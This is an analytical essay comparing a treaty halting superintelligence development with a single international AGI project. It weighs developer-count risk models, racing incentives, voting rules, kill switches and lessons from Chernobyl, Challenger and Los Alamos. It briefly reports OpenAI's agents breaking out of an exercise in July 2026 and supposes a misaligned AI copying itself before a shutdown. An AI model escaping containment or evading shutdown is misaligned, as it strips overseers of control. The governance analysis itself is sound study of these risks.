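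This reply matters less to people who expect alignment to be hard, because they doubt that a superintelligence would obey its owners. They have more reason to fear extinction than a permanent dictatorship, and a halt would guard against both.

MIRI's answer compares a halt with the present race, but a joint project would also need inspectors to monitor chips around the world, and it would control the most powerful AI. Carlsmith worries more about concentrated power when governments put all development into a single project, such as a "CERN for AI". A halt would not create a developer with that much power, but it might require decades of surveillance, and inspectors would need to know what researchers were working on as well as what their chips were doing.

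### Halt first, project later

The treaty would remain in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open, but they suggest that alignment researchers should first have years of success in their field and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong government controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. A halt that went as planned could therefore end with something very like a joint project.

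So the two camps disagree partly about the order of steps. Hausenloy and colleagues would set up MAGIC first and let its researchers look for a safe way to build advanced AI. MIRI's drafters want researchers to know how to align superintelligence before anyone starts building it. But some disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted MIRI's order, because Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can solve alignment without first becoming more intelligent.

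Governments might also find it easier to end a halt by allowing one project than by allowing several. To approve a new system, an international body would have to examine how it worked. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed inspectors would soon reach China, where a secret project might use it. Rival countries might therefore refuse to submit their systems for approval. If they were willing to share their secrets, they would have less reason to keep their projects separate.

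Supporters of a joint project point out that some faults may appear only in more capable systems, so it may be hard to meet the conditions without building them. The treaty partly addresses this, because the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations. If it did this often, though, it would create a small exception much like the one supporters of a joint project want. Carlsmith would prefer that developers have to meet a new safety standard before each further step. He thinks governments could probably restrain everyone for a few years but might well fail to sustain this for decades.

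### Who else supports a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 sets the same two conditions.

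Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way governments could implement the 2025 statement, but people could sign the statement without wanting anything so strict. The statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence, whereas the treaty would also prohibit training many models that companies have already released. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" and that he was simply asking for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. A supporter of a joint project could agree with Russell.

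Legislators have since proposed bans too. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines partly by an AI system's ability to get round or disable human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would also restrict the "precursors" developers could use to build it, and promote international agreement on a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

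In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and suspend other advanced AI development until the country has safety rules. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the superintelligence ban as permanent, which would make it stricter than MIRI's treaty in that respect. Sanders has also asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI (Zee News, *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*, 2026). Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, also wants an international ban on superintelligence, starting with bilateral agreements, but would let other AI development continue. Supporters of a prohibition therefore disagree about how much AI development to stop and whether it should ever resume.

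## Whether one developer is safer than many

Supporters of a joint project can admit that its researchers might fail and still argue that one developer is safer than several. Any of the companies now trying to build AGI could make a fatal mistake, and merging them would leave only one organisation that could.

Under simple assumptions, one developer is much safer than many. Suppose each of n developers independently has probability p of building a catastrophically misaligned system, and one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe. The probability that none of them builds one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, the risk is 10% with one developer and about 41% with five.

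### Shared flaws and separate mistakes

Different developers' alignment failures would be correlated, because AI companies train similar models in similar ways, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If their alignment methods all share a flaw, five developers will fail together, and a joint project using those methods will fail too.

Let c be the chance that the methods everyone uses share a fatal flaw. Suppose each developer still has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake of its own if they don't. With n developers, the total risk is c + (1 − c)(1 − 0.95ⁿ). Nobody has measured these chances, so the figures below are only illustrative.

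| Chance of a shared flaw (c) | Risk with one developer | Risk with five developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 22.6% | 17.6 points |
| 30% | 33.5% | 45.8% | 12.3 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 1.8 points |

Merging five developers into one prevents some separate mistakes, but those mistakes matter only if the developers' shared methods work. The benefit therefore shrinks as c, the chance that those methods fail, rises. Anyone who thinks present methods would probably fail should expect merging alone to help little. If c is 90%, merging raises humanity's chance of survival from 7.7% to 9.5%.

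Alignment could also be hard because developers with sound methods still have many chances to make a mistake. A merger would then reduce the risk much more. If the chance of a shared flaw, c, were 30% and each developer also had a 20% chance of its own fatal mistake, the total risk would be 44% with one developer and 77% with five. But the alchemists in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison had a shared flaw, so people who find the comparison convincing should expect little from a merger.

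The formula also assumes that each developer makes only one attempt. A joint project would probably train a series of increasingly capable systems, any of which could go wrong. If each of ten generations had a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the total risk would be about 40%, even if the methods had no shared flaw. If five developers each trained ten generations, the total risk would be about 92%. A joint project would therefore still be much safer than an equally ambitious race, while a halt would postpone every attempt.

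The project would be less risky if it learned from each system before training the next. If the chance of a mistake halved with every generation, the total risk across all ten would be about 10%. But each new system would also be more capable than the last, which might make mistakes more likely. The risk would also depend heavily on who approved each attempt.

### How competition affects safety

So far each developer's chance of failure has been fixed, but rivals might make a developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the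 winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Teams also have some enmity, e, towards one another. When e is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Another number, µ, measures the range of skill. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2 and five each choose 1/5, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so it has less reason to be careful.

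Information about rivals can make this worse. If every team knows everyone's skill, a leader with a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay in front. With the same values of µ and e, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But adding teams can also lower the risk. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a risk of about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still regard merging as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and recommend dividing teams only in very specific situations.

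People who expect alignment to be hard should reject this model's assumption that a team taking every precaution never fails. Under that assumption, a lone developer would be perfectly safe because it would have no reason to cut corners. A flaw in the methods all teams share is easy to add to the model, because it reduces every team's chance of success in the same proportion and leaves their choices unchanged. If the probability of such a flaw, c, were 90%, a lone developer would cause a disaster 90% of the time and five racing teams 98% of the time. Ending the race would then reduce the risk by 8 percentage points, compared with 80 if the methods were sound.

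Competing teams may also be unable to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, might race or hold back when it is intermediate, depending on what each expects of the other, and no longer race indefinitely when it is high. Hard alignment increases the danger, which encourages restraint, but it also slows safety research, which encourages racing. The firms must also judge the danger correctly, which seems doubtful when AI researchers disagree about it so widely.

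Other models also find that developers might stop without merging. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they can't monitor one another well, each waits for the others to give up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two competing countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

Monitoring helps in these newer models, whereas information about rivals is usually harmful in the 2013 model. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, and they can use what they know about each other only to judge how much they need to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can respond when it sees the other speed up, so cheating gains little. If firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint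 harder to sustain.

Fewer firms may still be safer if they do race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Consolidation can therefore make people better off, but only under some of the model's conditions.

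### One developer or one speed limit

A shared limit on speed might achieve most of what a merger would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. If all the laboratories follow the pace that is best for them jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

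Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so it is not a finding. The comparison between the cases is more useful. Going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69 points and leaves all three in business. A single laboratory in the model would have the same incentives as several bound by the rule, so the main advantage of a merger over the rule would be that officials had only one developer to watch.

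Gan assumes that the danger at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are, to isolate how competition affects their behaviour. In another version of the model, each laboratory adds a danger of its own. Adding competitors beyond three can then make each laboratory less eager to race, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five laboratories.

Publishing every discovery at once would end the race too, because no laboratory could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams learn how good their rivals are but not how to copy them. Gan warns that real laboratories would publish late or keep some findings private, and that foreign competitors would read whatever they published. A halt would make that last problem worse, since published methods would help anyone building AI in secret.

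The 6% figure depends on fast progress in alignment research. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later system by almost two-thirds, so less than six years is enough to remove most of it. Without such learning, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and development would not slow under either competing laboratories or a common rule. Someone who expects alignment to take decades would reject the 6% figure and want any speed limit to be close to a halt.

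Developers with similar technologies could be more likely to race, as well as to fail together. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are closely correlated. In that case, a merger would prevent fewer separate mistakes but might do more to reduce haste. They also find that some firms might wait too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' experiments.

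### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers could be more dangerous than one even if they did not want to compete. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but have to guess whether an action would be harmful. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

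The chance that at least one person takes a harmful action is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is now the number of people who could take it and p is each person's chance of misjudging it as good. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the action's true value is −1 and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, at least one would go ahead about 50% of the time.

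"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several ways to prevent one overly optimistic person from acting against the judgment of the rest. People could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting because they may be the most optimistic, or leave the decision to the group. American microbiologists made such a group decision in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. A joint project that decided by majority vote would stop the most optimistic laboratory from acting alone, and so would an enforced halt.

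A vote protects much less against errors that most voters share. If nearly everyone underestimates how hard alignment is, the median estimate will also be too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues also warn against limiting the vote to those who could take the action, because people who thought the action harmful may have stopped developing the ability to take it. A joint project staffed by today's AI companies would have this problem, since some of the researchers most worried about AGI, such as Jacob Coxon, have left those companies.

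The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when every member of a project has a veto. One member who overestimates the danger can block a safe step, much as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. People who expect alignment to be hard would probably accept this bias towards caution, because an unsafe step could kill everyone and an unnecessary refusal would usually only cause a delay.

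Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice, since much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Past failures also left survivors who could learn from them, as Australians did after introducing rabbits, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might leave none.

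### What a single project would lose

The opening formula can also support having many teams. If five teams each had an independent 10% chance of discovering how to align superintelligence, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%. This helps if one success is enough to solve the problem, but adding teams also raises the chance that at least one fails, which is dangerous if a single failure can cause a catastrophe. It would therefore make sense to have many teams looking for alignment methods and few or none building superintelligence, as long as people could recognise a good method and make everyone use it.

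A joint project could fund competing research teams, but they would share managers and probably models. The small network of laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest would preserve more variety. A halt could allow dozens of independent groups, though they would have to work on less capable systems. If the idea missing from alignment research could come from studying these weaker systems, a halt would be better suited to finding it than a single project.

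A single project would also have no rivals to find its mistakes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research in order to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer. They also have the expertise to expose malpractice. In July 2026 an outside firm, Hugging Face, raised the alarm about OpenAI's agents.

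If the only danger were that each developer might make its own fatal mistake, rivals would have to be very good at catching one another's mistakes to offset the added risk of having more developers. If each had a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake, five developers would have to catch about four in five of these mistakes to be as safe as one unchecked developer.

The comparison changes if rivals can also find the shared flaw. When c is 30%, their checking would have to reduce it to about 14% to make five developers as safe as one, but when c is 90%, reducing it to about 88% would be enough. People who expect alignment to be hard therefore have good reason to value independent criticism, even if it means having a few more developers. Supporters of a joint project can reply that the project would have time to find the flaw itself, which could reduce c much further. The outside scientists Brundage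 would invite could also help, if the project gave them full access and let them publish bad news.

A merged project would have more compute than any of its members, and could use it for larger training runs. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Bigger jumps between systems would give the project fewer chances to notice a problem while it was still small. But the project could also use the extra compute to test its models, or to run safer, less efficient designs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it more or less dangerous, depending on how many firms there are.

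The project would also keep its most dangerous models in one place. Forethought expects them to be harder to steal, because fewer security systems could fail and there would be more money for protecting the models. However, they would be more valuable to a thief, and spies might attack sooner, before the defences were ready. A very large project might also have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones. On balance, Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China.

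If someone stole the single project's model, there would be a second developer again. Five separate companies would give a thief more targets, but each would probably have a less capable model. Under a halt there would be no new frontier models to steal, though existing ones would still need protection.

Forethought is very unsure whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power too much. It doesn't expect a single project to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly, since governments could regulate competition between Western companies, and China might respond to centralisation by speeding up. The concern about China would not apply to a project that China had joined. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and says a higher estimate could change its conclusion.

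They suggest two compromises. A central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then give private companies access to models slightly behind its best. Alternatively, several companies could remain but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The AI Futures Project also prefers many developers under common limits. Requiring approval would prevent the most optimistic company from acting alone and leave rivals to check one another's work, but it would not protect against flawed methods that the companies and the central body all trusted.

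## How a joint project would decide to go further

If a central body has to approve each more capable system, a lot depends on how it decides. Its member governments could disagree even after reading the same safety test results. They might differ in their estimates of the chance of catastrophe or in their risk tolerance, which is the highest chance of catastrophe at which a government would still go ahead. Two governments that both put the risk at 1% may vote differently because one is more afraid of a rival or expects to gain more from AI.

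A voting rule combines the members' risk tolerances into a single limit. Suppose a project has nine members with one vote each, and the highest risks they would accept are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20%. If they agree on how risky a proposed system is, the limit depends only on how many votes are needed to approve the system.

| Rule | Votes needed | Highest risk the project would take |
|---|---|---|
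| Any member may go ahead alone | 1 | 20% |
| Simple majority | 5 | 2% |
| Two-thirds majority | 6 | 1% |
| Unanimity | 9 | 0.1% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a simple majority cuts the project's risk limit to a twentieth, even though each government's own tolerance stays the same. Letting any member go ahead alone brings back the unilateralist's curse, but with the decision made by the member with the highest risk tolerance rather than the most optimistic one. Under a simple majority rule, a member with 52% of the votes would set the limit at its own tolerance, whether that was 0.1% or 20%.

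In practice the members probably wouldn't agree on the risk. Los Alamos physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has an accepted way to calculate the chance that a new AI system is misaligned. A member that thinks the official estimate is three times too low will in effect divide its tolerance by three. If the member that accepts 2% did this, it would vote against any system with an official risk above 0.67%, and the limit under a simple majority would fall from 2% to 1%. The choice of who writes the official risk assessment could therefore affect the outcome as much as the choice of voting rule.

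If alignment is hard, the voting rule matters most when only some members realise it. A project of nine governments would refuse to build a superintelligence under any of these rules if all nine thought present methods would probably fail, and would approve it unanimously if all nine wrongly put the risk at 0.05%. If the members were divided, one who saw the danger could block the proposal under a unanimity rule, but it would take four under a two-thirds rule and five under a simple majority.

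### What the United States could decide alone

Under MacAskill's design, most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply by itself with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. None could pass without the United States, and any four of the other founders could block one. If the founders had the tolerances in the example, and the United States was the member that accepts 10%, the limit would be 10% for ordinary decisions and at most 1% for major ones.

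So it matters a great deal whether a larger training run would count as a major decision. In the main text of Forethought's proposal, MacAskill gives three examples of major decisions: the basic principles the AI must follow, the release of model weights, and deployment. The draft treaty in the appendix adds several more, such as which company to hire and how to enforce the rules. Training a more capable model is on neither list. The draft treaty instead requires AI development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. AI companies use this name for documents that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable.

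Members would therefore vote on the conditions for training larger models, but perhaps not on whether a particular model met them. Since decisions outside the list need only a simple majority, the United States could presumably settle that question alone. A policy that required a particular test result would leave it little discretion, but one that required adequate safeguards would let it decide what was adequate. MacAskill also doesn't say what would happen if the members failed to agree on a policy. If training had to wait, the most cautious countries would be in a strong position, but if it could start anyway, the United States would have little reason to compromise.

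The vote on deployment might come too late to make up for this. A misaligned system could do harm while developers were still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of an exercise in July 2026. The project might also use a new model internally to do AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion. MacAskill doesn't say whether such use would count as deployment.

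The appendix weakens the rule for major decisions too, by leaving out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the equity between them, so the United States would just reach two-thirds of the votes if all of them supported it. It could also reach two-thirds without any of them, if a single outside country had bought 15% and sided with it. Companies' equity would carry no votes. If members counted only voting equity, and companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points that MacAskill reserves for later investors, the United States would have exactly two-thirds of the votes on its own.

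These may just be gaps in the drafting. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, and he could close the gaps by classifying every large training run as a major decision and restoring the founders' condition. But he gives the United States control of most decisions because he thinks it would otherwise refuse to join, and that country might care about controlling training more than almost anything else.

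The consortium he took as his model made a similar compromise. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European countries had to agree. But for decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days.

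A rule of this kind makes sense when the main harm from disagreement is a delayed satellite. In an AGI project, it would let a dangerous proposal pass because two months had gone by. If the nine members in the example started with a two-thirds rule and fell back on a simple majority, the highest risk they would accept would double from 1% to 2%.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, so the formal rules may matter less than the bargaining around them. A government worried about a new system might drop its objection in return for a larger share of the profits. Countries outside the project would have no vote to bargain with, though a misaligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous to them.

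### Whether a kill switch is a veto

The kill switches in MacAskill's design might give the founders another way to block a training run. If any one leader could use them alone, the most cautious founder could stop any run, and the limit in the example would fall to 0.1%. If several leaders had to act together, the limit would be higher. MacAskill doesn't specify how many leaders would be needed, and he leaves the switches out of the draft treaty. He intends them as a defence against an American seizure of the project, so it is unclear whether a leader could lawfully use them to stop a run the members had approved.

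Even a leader with the right to shut down the data centres might hesitate to use it. A government loses little by voting against a proposal, but a shutdown could ruin work worth billions of dollars and start a serious quarrel with the United States. A leader who would vote against taking a 1% risk might wait for much stronger evidence before turning everything off, and by then the AI might have copied itself somewhere else. The US government could disconnect the switches in the half of the data centres that would be on American soil. A leader who could act alone could also threaten to shut the project down unless it paid for his cooperation.

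Dividing up the encrypted weights would work better as a veto than a kill switch in one respect, because nobody could run a finished model until six founders agreed, whereas a kill switch does nothing until somebody uses it. But the computers need working weights throughout training, so dividing them would probably not prevent an accident before the model was finished. Once the founders had unlocked a model, they would also have to trust that nobody had kept a copy. MacAskill proposes the measure only if it is technically feasible.

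### The danger of deciding many times

So far the members have considered one proposal, but a project lasting decades would have to consider many. Suppose its board approves only 2% of dangerous proposals. If it receives 100 dangerous proposals, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The chance passes 50% after 35. To keep it below 10% over all 100, the board could approve no more than about one dangerous proposal in 950.

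That assumes the board's mistakes are independent. If the board always relied on one test, its mistakes would be correlated, like those of developers who share a method. A 2% chance that the test was useless would then mean a 2% chance of disaster, however many proposals the board considered. People who expect alignment to be hard would think the test far more likely to be useless.

Researchers can revise a rejected proposal and submit it again, but a decision to build a superintelligence may be irreversible. If researchers submitted the same dangerous proposal every year for 30 years, and the board had a 2% chance of wrongly approving it each time, there would be about a 45% chance that the board approved it at least once.

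The governments that vote would change as well. Forty years covers ten American presidential terms. If the administration in each term had an independent 10% chance of being willing to take a disastrous risk, the chance of at least one such administration would be 65%. Such an administration would be very dangerous if the United States could approve training runs alone, but less so if six founders had to agree, because several governments would have to become reckless at once.

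Members should therefore apply their risk tolerance to the whole project rather than to each vote. A government that would accept a total risk of 2% could accept only about 0.2% at each step if it expected ten equally risky steps. That is lower than the tolerance of all but one member in the example.

### Chernobyl and Challenger

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a board could keep its error rate anywhere near 2%. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they worry that officials would see approving research as part of their job, or would feel awkward about disappointing so many eager scientists. The officials might have to refuse thousands of proposals while researchers promised them a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they know less about institutions than about AI, but they think that "three delays seems to be the human limit", based on two disasters in 1986. They say that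 the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a fatal safety test because they had already aborted it three times, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays.

Chernobyl does not fit this description well. Yudkowsky and Soares cite *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment of the disaster's causes by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The disaster happened during a test of whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply could power the reactor's cooling pumps as it slowed down. The page they cite describes earlier tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985 but does not call them aborted. Engineers carried out the 1982 test and found that the turbine could not supply suitable power for long enough, so they modified the equipment and tried again.

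There is better evidence of pressure from the day of the final test at Chernobyl. A request from the Kiev power grid had delayed the work by about nine hours. The test was planned for 700 megawatts, but the operators lost control of the power, could bring it back to only 200, and carried on. The IAEA advisers said they "did not stop and think". A Soviet summary quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986) gave their motive as "an effort to finish the experiment faster". That summary mostly blamed the operators, while the advisers later gave more weight to the reactor's design. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods probably increased the power at first. Engineers had discovered this fault at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it.

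The operators therefore did not know how dangerous the test was, and they might have stopped if they had known. But a Soviet commission, whose findings the advisers reprinted, reported that when safety required a shutdown and economics favoured keeping a reactor running, people had usually kept it running. This is much like the habit Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Challenger is also a mixed example. NASA postponed the launch four times, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Yudkowsky and Soares mention all four in a note, but don't count the earliest because it came a month before the launch. Delays to the previous shuttle flight caused two of the postponements, and a forecast of bad weather caused another. The fourth came the day before the accident, when a faulty hatch handle held up the countdown until the crosswinds were too strong. None of the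 postponements were related to the O-rings, the rubber seals that failed in one of the booster rockets.

Hardly anyone had told the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger about the problem with the O-rings. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far colder. Their managers overruled them, and a NASA project manager chose not to tell his superiors about the concern. The Presidential Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the senior officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

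Lower down, though, managers had been under pressure to fly for years. NASA was planning for 24 flights a year by 1990, and the Presidential Commission found that even nine in 1985 had strained its resources. After an O-ring failed on a flight that year, the manager of the booster project imposed a formal restriction on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. Managers had come to regard the faulty seals as "an acceptable flight risk", according to the commission's report (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 1986). The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people find it easier to regard a fault as normal each time it does no harm. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes her view that the same culture lasted until NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

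This is a more worrying precedent for a joint project than a board that loses patience after three delays. The project's researchers might see small signs of misalignment in one model after another, see nothing terrible follow, and gradually stop reporting them. The board could then approve a dangerous system without overruling a warning.

### Separating approval from development

Some institutions have kept refusing under pressure. In 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence of its safety despite repeated pressure from the company, and she was still withholding approval over a year later when doctors found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey judged drugs that other people had developed, so a refusal did not mean that her own project had failed.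 But she had to hold out only for months, and harm to patients abroad proved her right. A board that refused to build a superintelligence might have to hold out for decades and might never get such clear proof.

The International Whaling Commission has refused for much longer. Governments set it up in 1946 partly to help the whaling industry develop in an orderly way, but its members voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling and have kept the ban since it took effect in 1986. An agency founded partly to support an industry can therefore restrain it for decades. It helped that many countries with no whaling industry had joined, and that lifting the ban requires three-quarters of the votes. Japan failed to get the ban lifted in 2018 and left the following year to resume commercial whaling. Supporters of a joint project would fear that a frustrated member with a large stock of chips would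 do much the same, leaving to continue development on its own.

NASA readily called off a shuttle launch when the crosswinds were too strong. It had set a limit in advance, anyone could read the measurement, and nobody on the launch team had to prove that the shuttle would crash. The limit on launches with faulty O-rings was much weaker because the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it. A joint project could set limits on its models in advance and forbid its own managers to waive them, but it would still need a way to measure misalignment as reliably as instruments measure wind speed, which nobody currently has.

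Another remedy is to require approval from people who don't run the project. The IAEA advisers thought that independent review of the reactor and formal approval for changes to its design and procedures would have done much to prevent the Chernobyl accident. They wanted a regulator with enough money, enforcement powers and government support to resist the pressure to produce electricity. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to NASA's teleconference about the O-rings the night before the Challenger launch.

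MacAskill's plan only partly separates building the AI from approving its deployment. A private company would build it and governments would approve its deployment, but those governments would also own shares in the project and receive its profits. A separate safety body with no shares and its own access to the models could have the power to refuse any training run, even one the board had approved.

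If the safety body and the board each wrongly approved 2% of dangerous proposals, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 0.04%. Over 100 dangerous proposals, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 4%, compared with 87% if only one of them decided. If the safety body relied on the board's evidence and caught only half of the board's mistakes, the chance would be 63%.

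A halt would still require such decisions. Somebody would have to judge when its conditions were met, and MIRI's technical body could allow some larger training runs for safety research. But that body's officials would not run a laboratory or depend on one for their budget. They would also probably receive fewer dangerous proposals, because no legal project would employ researchers to build ever more capable systems.

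## The Los Alamos study of igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb asked whether it could set fire to the air and kill everyone. He and his colleagues calculated that it could not, and they were right. Supporters of a joint project can cite this as a case where scientists checked a risk of extinction and then went ahead safely.

### From Teller's question to the Trinity test

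In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Atomic bombs release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei are light enough to fuse, so he asked whether a bomb might start a reaction in the atmosphere that would spread around the world.

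Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, travelled to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe worked through the physics. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller, then Oppenheimer when he came back. Bethe had noticed unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

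Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. By the first bomb test, at the Trinity site on 16 July 1945, the danger had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior overseers, briefly thought it had caught fire because the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

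The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, but it is unclear how closely its reasoning matched that of LA-602. Bethe said the answer was absolutely clear before Trinity, but in October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, though, so he had a reason to make it sound safe by comparison.

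### How the calculation worked

A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would add to very hot air each second with the energy the air would lose as radiation.

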